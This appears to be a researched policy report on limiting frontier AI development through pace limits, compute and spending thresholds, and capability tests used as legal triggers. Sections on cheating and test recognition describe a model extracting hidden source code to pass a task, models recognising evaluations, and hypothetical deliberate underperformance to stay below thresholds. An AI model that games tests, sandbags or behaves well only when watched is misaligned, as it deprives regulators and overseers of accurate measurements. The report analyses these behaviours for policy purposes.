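A legislature could avoid having to classify research by limiting how fast capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. The obvious place for such a limit in federal law would be the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined on 19 November 2026. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models, with states free to go further. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, so its terms could change.

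A limit on capabilities would need an agreed scale. Lifland and colleagues suggest something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number, with some secret tests to discourage cheating. Suppose the law allowed a rise of 15 points a year, and a company's new model scored 30 points higher than its last one. The company would have broken the law by accident, since nobody can know the score beforehand, and the regulator would have to decide whether the company must delete the model or lock it away for a year. To avoid that decision, a company might train the model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could often detect this by further training the model on research tasks to see what it can do.

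A limit on computing power would avoid such accidents, but AI research agents are most likely to improve a different input, ideas. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* guesses that better algorithms, data and other software improvements produced about half of the progress in AI over five years. A rule that allowed research computing to grow by 50% a year would not limit these software improvements, which automation could make much faster.

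Congress would also have to choose a baseline period, and METR's finding illustrates why that choice matters. If Congress had limited each company to its average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic would already be going at about twice the limit. If Congress used the pace of late 2026 as the baseline, Anthropic would comply by staying at the higher pace.

### Objections from both sides

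Some critics think that regulating pace concedes too much. Representative Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Stopping development would also be easier to audit than slowing it. As a stopgap until better rules are ready, Lifland and colleagues describe how a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors would then have no research to classify.

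Amodei's main reply is that authoritarian states would keep going. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who would like stronger rules, argues on his blog thezvi that this is a reason against a unilateral pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause would apply even then, but Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain in the essay why he believes companies can build AI safely.

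Other critics think the proposals would protect the companies that asked for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that incumbents get to write rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" and then shut others out. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear, meaning that it was using regulation to hold back competitors. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called Anthropic's June 2026 call for the option of a slowdown a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

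Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. The company has since postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sincere company can still benefit from a rule, so it makes more sense to ask whom the rule would burden. A waiting period that covers only frontier models burdens the leaders most and does not affect a start-up far behind them. Required shares of computing power would burden a newcomer more, because it has few customers and could hardly devote 70% of its chips to serving them. Legislators could exempt small companies, but the rule would then miss a small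 company that is efficient.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would do so. An agency with an open-ended power to extend a waiting period could use it to hold back a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues point out that limits on computing power apply equally to every frontier company, which makes favouritism easier to see. A fixed waiting period has the same advantage. If Congress also wanted to allow extensions, it could limit them as the FRONTIER Act limits emergency orders.

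The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because companies and countries that do not slow down could gain on those that do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 while Anthropic was delaying its own. An American law would fix that problem among American companies but could not bind Chinese ones. If the law cut American progress by a quarter and Chinese companies kept their present pace, a six-month American lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in two years.

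That assumes the two countries' progress is independent. Lifland and colleagues estimate the American lead at about four to eight months, but think China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so time spent on security might lengthen the lead. And if China came close to taking the lead, the United States could lift its limits. That would work only if legislators could tell how close China was and had written the limits so that they could be lifted quickly.

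Ball objects that the limits would hold back useful work. Faster AI research could bring better medicines and materials sooner, and AI companies rely on their models to monitor other models and find security holes. He would instead require outside evaluators, audits and disclosure of alarming incidents. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he had opposed legal standards for frontier models for the time being because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. His objection to the limits is strongest against a 5% limit on capability research. A 60-day wait with an exemption for safety work would preserve nearly all the benefits he describes, though they might arrive somewhat later.

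## Whether compute and spending still identify the most dangerous models

Most of the laws and bills described so far identify frontier developers by training compute, sometimes combined with revenue or research spending. That works only if the most dangerous models are also among those that took the most compute or money to make. Supporters of compute thresholds think this is still true. Critics think it is becoming less true, so a threshold will cover more and more large models that pose little danger and miss small ones that pose a lot.

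### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that the link between compute and danger was already too weak for lawmakers to rely on. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy paper that draws on her essay, disputes both steps in that link, from compute to ability and from ability to danger. Better data and designs can raise ability without much more compute, and the danger also depends on where and how people use the model.

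Cohere's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion, so the 6 × N × D formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. Llama therefore outperformed a model that took about five times as much compute to train. Cohere had an interest in the argument, since its own models were among the small ones it praised.

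Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. They propose using the threshold more narrowly, to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. This works even if a small model from 2024 beats a big one from 2023, as long as the best models of 2024 are among the biggest of 2024. They rely on the Commission's power to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

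Some evidence suggests that compute still predicts ability when methods stay the same. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, treated Meta's Llama 3 family as a natural experiment. Meta released the family's eight text-only models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so their algorithms were probably similar. Benchmark scores rose with compute across the family, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted. The critics' examples mostly compare models built at different times or by different methods.

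### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, compared 231 language models by date, training compute and how well they predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this estimate to argue that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware.

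Other estimates are much higher. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The estimates may differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. A measure based on text prediction misses most of the gains from post-training, while a measure based on benchmarks includes them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmarks and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

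Small developers may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the improvements tested helped equally at every scale, but together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Other improvements help only developers who keep adding compute. If those account for most of the progress, a developer with a small cluster cannot rely on better algorithms alone to reach a frontier capability, and the calculation below exaggerates how fast capabilities spread to small training runs.

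### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C / gᵗ after t years. At the threefold rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then build a model with that capability using a ninth of the compute that California's SB 53 sets as its threshold. About five weeks later, the compute needed would also drop below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

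The table shows how long that takes at different rates. The model counts come from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which draws on Epoch AI's database, consulted at the end of 2024.

| Line | Efficiency improves 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year | Known to be above the line, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | At the start | At the start | At the start | No models |
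| 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months | About 20 models |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months | Fewer than 40 organisations |
| 10²³ | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months | Hundreds of models |

To keep catching the capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold at the same rate. If the rate is threefold a year, they would have to cut the threshold by about 42% at every half-yearly review. If it is sixtyfold, they would have to halve the threshold every two months, which no legislature could do and few agencies would attempt.

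Lowering the compute threshold to catch new, efficient models also catches old ones. GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by outside estimates, so lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cover it, though its abilities are no longer a major concern. Erben and colleagues raise this problem and mention a possible fix, taking a model's development date into account. For example, the threshold might be 10²⁶ for models trained in 2024, 3.3 × 10²⁵ for 2025 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ for 2026. Regulators would have to choose how fast the threshold falls, which is about threefold a year in this example. If the compute needed for a given level of ability actually fell tenfold a year, the 2026 threshold would be 11 times too high.

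A compute ceiling has to keep falling as algorithms improve, and it may eventually stop working. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on AI research too. He warns that a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 35% utilisation, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall to that level in a little over ten years at threefold annual progress, and in under three years at sixtyfold. Nobody knows whether either kind of progress could continue that far.

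### Ability that the training total does not show

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best single piece of evidence for the critics. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

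Ho and colleagues provide a way to see how far ahead GPT-5 was. They gave each model a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D on one scale, using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model's expected result on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α reflects how similar in difficulty the benchmark's tasks are. If C equals D, the model gets half of them right. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and an α of 4, the formula predicts 22% for GPT-4.5 and 73% for GPT-5. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead of a model that probably took more compute. The scale measures general performance, however, and says little about any particular dangerous skill.

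Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024 they learned to train models to reason through problems at length, and Epoch estimates very roughly that this let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The total falls about ninefold, as much as it would after two years of efficiency improving threefold a year.

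Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and no training threshold counts that. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, while staying a factor of ten below the EU's threshold. They think the exchange can go further in mathematics and coding, but doubt that many developers would use it to avoid a law, because it makes every answer much more expensive. That expense matters much less to an attacker than to a company whose chatbot has millions of users. If a normal request costs a tenth of a cent, one with 1,000 times the compute costs a dollar, and someone trying to break into a power company may need only a few thousand such requests.

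Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU, American and British threshold regimes he examined account for inference. He still considers training thresholds useful for initial screening. Erben and colleagues exclude inference after release because a developer's customers mostly decide how much to use. This division of duties is sensible, but it leaves the developer's regulator with a poor idea of what the model can do.

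A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. Microsoft's Orca learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large "incognito" teacher, never release it, and sell only a student model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 closes this loophole because it covers any company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, even if the model was never released, but it does not cover a company that only distils somebody else's model. Pistillo and Villalobos would either apply the duties to any student whose teacher is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Enforcing either rule requires knowing where the training data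 came from, and a small developer has good reason not to keep records.

Model expansion saves less compute. The developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one and trains from there, so the larger model has less to learn. Experiments found savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method. A model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch would take between 4.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ with expansion, so it could fall on either side of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Many of the experiments used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by present standards.

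| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | What a 10²⁶ model might need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to reason | About 10× less pre-training | About 10²⁵ |
| Much more inference per request | About 100× | About 10²⁴ |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Up to about 10× | About 10²⁵ |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ |

Multiplying these savings together would count some gains twice. Reasoning models already gain partly by using more inference, so two of the rows overlap, and estimates of yearly progress based on benchmarks probably include some of the same gains.

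### Whether new dangers still appear first in the largest training efforts

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that the savings mostly help developers who are catching up. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. A leader that finds a more efficient method usually uses the savings to train a better model, so the newest and least understood abilities should still appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

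Defenders of compute thresholds can also argue that the gains from reasoning training, which took little compute, were a one-off. Post-training began at about 1% of pre-training compute. If it grows tenfold every four months, which is one estimate from Epoch AI, it reaches 10% after four months and equals pre-training after eight. After that, scaling it further takes as much compute as scaling pre-training. Epoch therefore expected compute per model to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. But researchers could find another method that improves models with little compute, and a threshold would again miss the improvement at first.

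The evidence from 2025 is mixed. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as medium risk for chemical and biological weapons in February. In August it treated GPT-5 as High, as a precaution and under a revised framework, although Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute. Epoch also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute (under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP). These models would fall above the EU's threshold and below California's.

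Those figures weigh against one of the defenders' proposals, a threshold that rises automatically to stay at a tenth of the largest training run. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest run would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2025, and a threshold at a tenth of that would have missed most of the best models. Some of the largest runs also produced unexceptional models. Epoch notes that Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform rivals' best models.

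DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, fits the defenders' account better. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If post-training made up a fifth of the total, the total was about 4.1 × 10²⁴, well below every threshold for advanced models. R1 was impressive, but it came several months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But followers like R1 usually arrive soon. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A threshold that reliably caught the first model with a dangerous ability would therefore give regulators only months of warning.

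GPT-6 Astra would be an important test because it has a Critical rating in cybersecurity. If Epoch's forecast was right, Astra took more compute to train than GPT-4.5, and the most serious cyber ability so far came from a very large training effort. But that is only a forecast, and this report has no estimate of the compute used to train Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026, so the defenders' claim remains untested on the models that matter most.

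### Revenue and research spending

The final training run is only part of what a company spends on a model. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This includes experiments as well as final runs, and media reports indicate that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. So research spending probably rose by about 80% while the training compute of OpenAI's newest flagship fell.

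In this case spending tracked progress better than FLOP did. A test based on research spending would count the experiments that led to a new method and the synthetic data that went into the model, both of which are hard to handle under the rules for counting FLOP. OpenAI's research spending would also have exceeded Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold in both years, at about five times that amount in the first and nine times in the second. But the evidence covers only one company over two years, and the 2024 figure depends on how Epoch spread the cost of chips over time.

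Spending shows which companies are likely to reach a new ability first, but not which of their models has it. It also misses followers, who can copy an expensive discovery cheaply. Revenue seems to be a weaker guide than spending, since a start-up can train a frontier model before it has any revenue.

A limit on the cost of a single training run would fare worst. Erben and colleagues point out that it would need adjusting for cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute gets 1.35 times cheaper, the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold in one year and sixteenfold in two. A capability that required a $70 million training run in 2024 would then cost about $4.3 million in 2026.

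### Data that would settle the argument

To test whether compute still identifies the most dangerous models, someone would have to compare each model's dangerous abilities with its training compute. When a model first reaches a given level of danger, the developer would record its total compute, divided into pre-training, post-training and synthetic data, and its test scores at several levels of inference compute. A regulator could then check whether the model was among the 10 or 20 largest of its time. If the regulator also recorded when the next few developers reached the same level, and with how much compute, it could work out how fast the compute needed for that ability was falling. Existing estimates of this rate are for general performance, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a model to help with a cyberattack falls at the same rate.

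The EU is well placed to start, because the AI Act already lets the AI Office ask providers of general-purpose models how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues also suggest that authorities pay for experiments that train models with and without a particular improvement, to measure what it contributes. These experiments would be very expensive at frontier scale.

Even with good records, an answer would take time, because few models reach a new level of danger in any year. If regulators recorded ten such models and nine were among the 20 largest, the 95% confidence interval for the share that a top-20 filter catches would still extend down to about 56%.

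## Whether capability tests can carry legal consequences

If rules based on compute and spending miss some dangerous models, a legislature can try to test models' abilities directly. The results would determine whether a company may release a model or has broken the law. That works only if two competent testers would reach the same finding about the same model, and if a court would accept it. People who study these tests disagree about how close they come to meeting these conditions.

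Regulators increasingly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the sceptics' case that benchmarks are an unreliable basis for rules if the best models already score near the maximum or developers have trained for the test. The reply is that officials in other fields routinely act on imperfect tests and have ways of allowing for the errors.

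### Time horizons

The best-known measure of general ability is METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its roughly 100 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, and models usually finish much faster than people.

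A time horizon is appealing as a basis for a legal threshold because anyone can understand a number of hours, but the estimates are imprecise. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Some of the imprecision comes from choices that a statute would have to settle, such as how to average completion times. Suppose three people finish a task in 5, 10 and 40 hours. The ordinary average is 18.3 hours, but METR uses the geometric mean, which is 12.6. Switching to the ordinary average would raise the average times across METR's tasks by about 25%.

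### Eleven months of progress in one interval

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The horizons of the best models had been doubling about every four months. The number of doublings between the two ends of the interval is

log₂(55 / 8.5) ≈ 2.7,

and 2.7 doublings take about 11 months. Measured from 16 hours, the lower end is nearly four months of progress behind and the upper end about seven months ahead. If a law had imposed duties at a horizon of 16 hours, nobody could have said whether they applied to this model.

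The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the same point about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. According to The Decoder, METR calls results above 16 hours "unstable and less meaningful" but says its tasks could still reveal a model far ahead of the rest.

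METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Testers may therefore be able to apply a 16-hour threshold now that the leading models are well past it. A legislature would more likely want a threshold just ahead of the best models, where testers have the fewest tasks. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the best models are still hard to measure.

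### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a task by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of a model's capability therefore depends on how the tester treats such runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
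|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of about 24, which is roughly 18 months of progress if the figures double every four months. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

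It is unclear whether a law should count cheating on a test as failure. Doing so makes sense if the law is about useful work, but if it is about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into its own test has demonstrated part of the relevant skill. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers who used the same tasks but wrote their own instructions could get different results.

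### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes along the questions, supplies tools and controls how much the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much the harness can change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

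If a law had set a threshold at 80%, Astra would have scored below it on the standard harness and above it on the other. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it used, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). On the other harness, it scored above 96% at every reasoning setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue before Astra's release, describing how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Comparing models tested with different harnesses can also mislead people. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made such a comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%.

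ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from a standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and one to show what a model can do with its maker's tools. For a law about danger, the second seems more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever works best. But developers know their models best, so the regulator would depend on the company to reveal the setup that makes its model look most dangerous. *Position* (2025) argues that most evaluations treat a score as a measurement of capability without defining "capability". A statute could at least specify whether "capability" means performance under fixed conditions or the best performance anyone can obtain.

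### Faults in the tests

OpenAI's audits found faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for years to compare models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only around 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Under a legal threshold of 90%, a model that solved every problem correctly could have failed while one that had memorised the answers passed.

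In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation error that had affected its published horizons. Such corrections are a sign of careful testers, but a company that had delayed a release because of the old figure might want compensation.

Some dangers have hardly any public tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in a collection of widely used benchmarks by the categories of risk in the EU's rules. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Specialist testers have private evaluations for several of these risks, so regulators are better equipped than the counts suggest, but existing public benchmarks still offer little that could be written into law.

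### Whether testers agree

Some evidence suggests that separate testers can reach similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimated that Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got 30 minutes using only mathematics. The agreement is encouraging, but the forum post's estimate could have been anywhere from eight minutes to an hour, and few of the tasks were still too hard for Astra.

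Agreement is lower where people have to judge the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper proposes minimum agreement of 0.70 or 0.80 for tests that people rely on, but warns that meeting even these minimums could become a formality. Perfect agreement among experts would still not show that a test measures the right thing.

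Experts with the same data may also disagree over whether it meets a written threshold. METR, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, estimated a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, while Anthropic had published 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Both figures fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's investor filing treated the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration as not yet reached, but Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR saw at the company had "multiple plausible interpretations".

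### From a test score to real harm

A model may do well on a test and much worse at the work the test is supposed to represent. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies can train models on that kind of task. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

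Company data shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at a few hours at most, while METR's tasks suggested about a week. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that forecasts based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed professionals who had never seen the project before, whereas a company's researchers know their own projects well and would finish the same job sooner.

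Biology has the most direct evidence on whether test scores translate into a dangerous skill. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, against 22.1% for expert virologists in their own specialities. That suggests a chatbot can give a novice expert advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory test of this by Active Site, a research organisation. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They then attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without.

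Each group had about 76 people. Four succeeded with AI and five without it. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial would have needed more than 600 participants to reliably detect a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that.

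The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. Its results also don't cover people with some training, whom AI might help more. So a regulator could not use it to clear a current model. But it shows that a company whose model gets an alarming score on a written test could reasonably ask a court to require evidence that the score leads to harm. The results of a trial that took months would arrive after the next model had replaced the one tested.

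Time horizons have a similar problem, because the significance of a 50% success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who fails to break into a network can usually try again. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model could be well below a legal threshold set at 50% success and still be dangerous to any network it could attack repeatedly.

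### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one automated safety check.

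Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. A model may also notice without mentioning it, so counts of such remarks probably underestimate how often models notice.

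Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises the test in 30% of attempts and deliberately fails those. It would score 42% and fall below a legal threshold of 50%. There is little public evidence that current models often do this on tests of skill, and in the cheating described above, the model was trying to raise its score. The concern is greater for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys instructions to stop, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to detect tests without its developer intending it.

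### How other regulators use uncertain tests

Regulators usually set limits despite uncertainty. They can add a margin, repeat the test or put the burden of proof on the firm. In England, the drink-driving limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. A driver gives two samples, only the lower reading counts, and police have generally not prosecuted below 40. Food additive regulators often set limits by dividing the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100. Drug companies must show that their products are safe and effective, so a drug with an inconclusive trial stays off the market.

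A margin can protect either whoever is being regulated or the public. The extra five micrograms protect drivers from a faulty reading, and the factor of 100 protects people who eat the food. For AI, a rule that protects companies would impose duties only if the whole confidence interval was above the threshold, while a rule that protects the public would impose them if any part of the interval was above it. The table applies both rules to a 16-hour threshold, using figures METR had published by June 2026.

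| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Covered if the whole interval is above 16 hours | Covered if any part is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | No | Yes |
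| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | No | Yes |

The first rule covers none of the five models and the second covers four, including one with an estimate below five hours. An imprecise test can still settle a clear case. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models despite its wide interval, and neither rule would cover it. The imprecision matters only for models near the threshold, but with intervals this wide, that includes most leading models for nearly a year.

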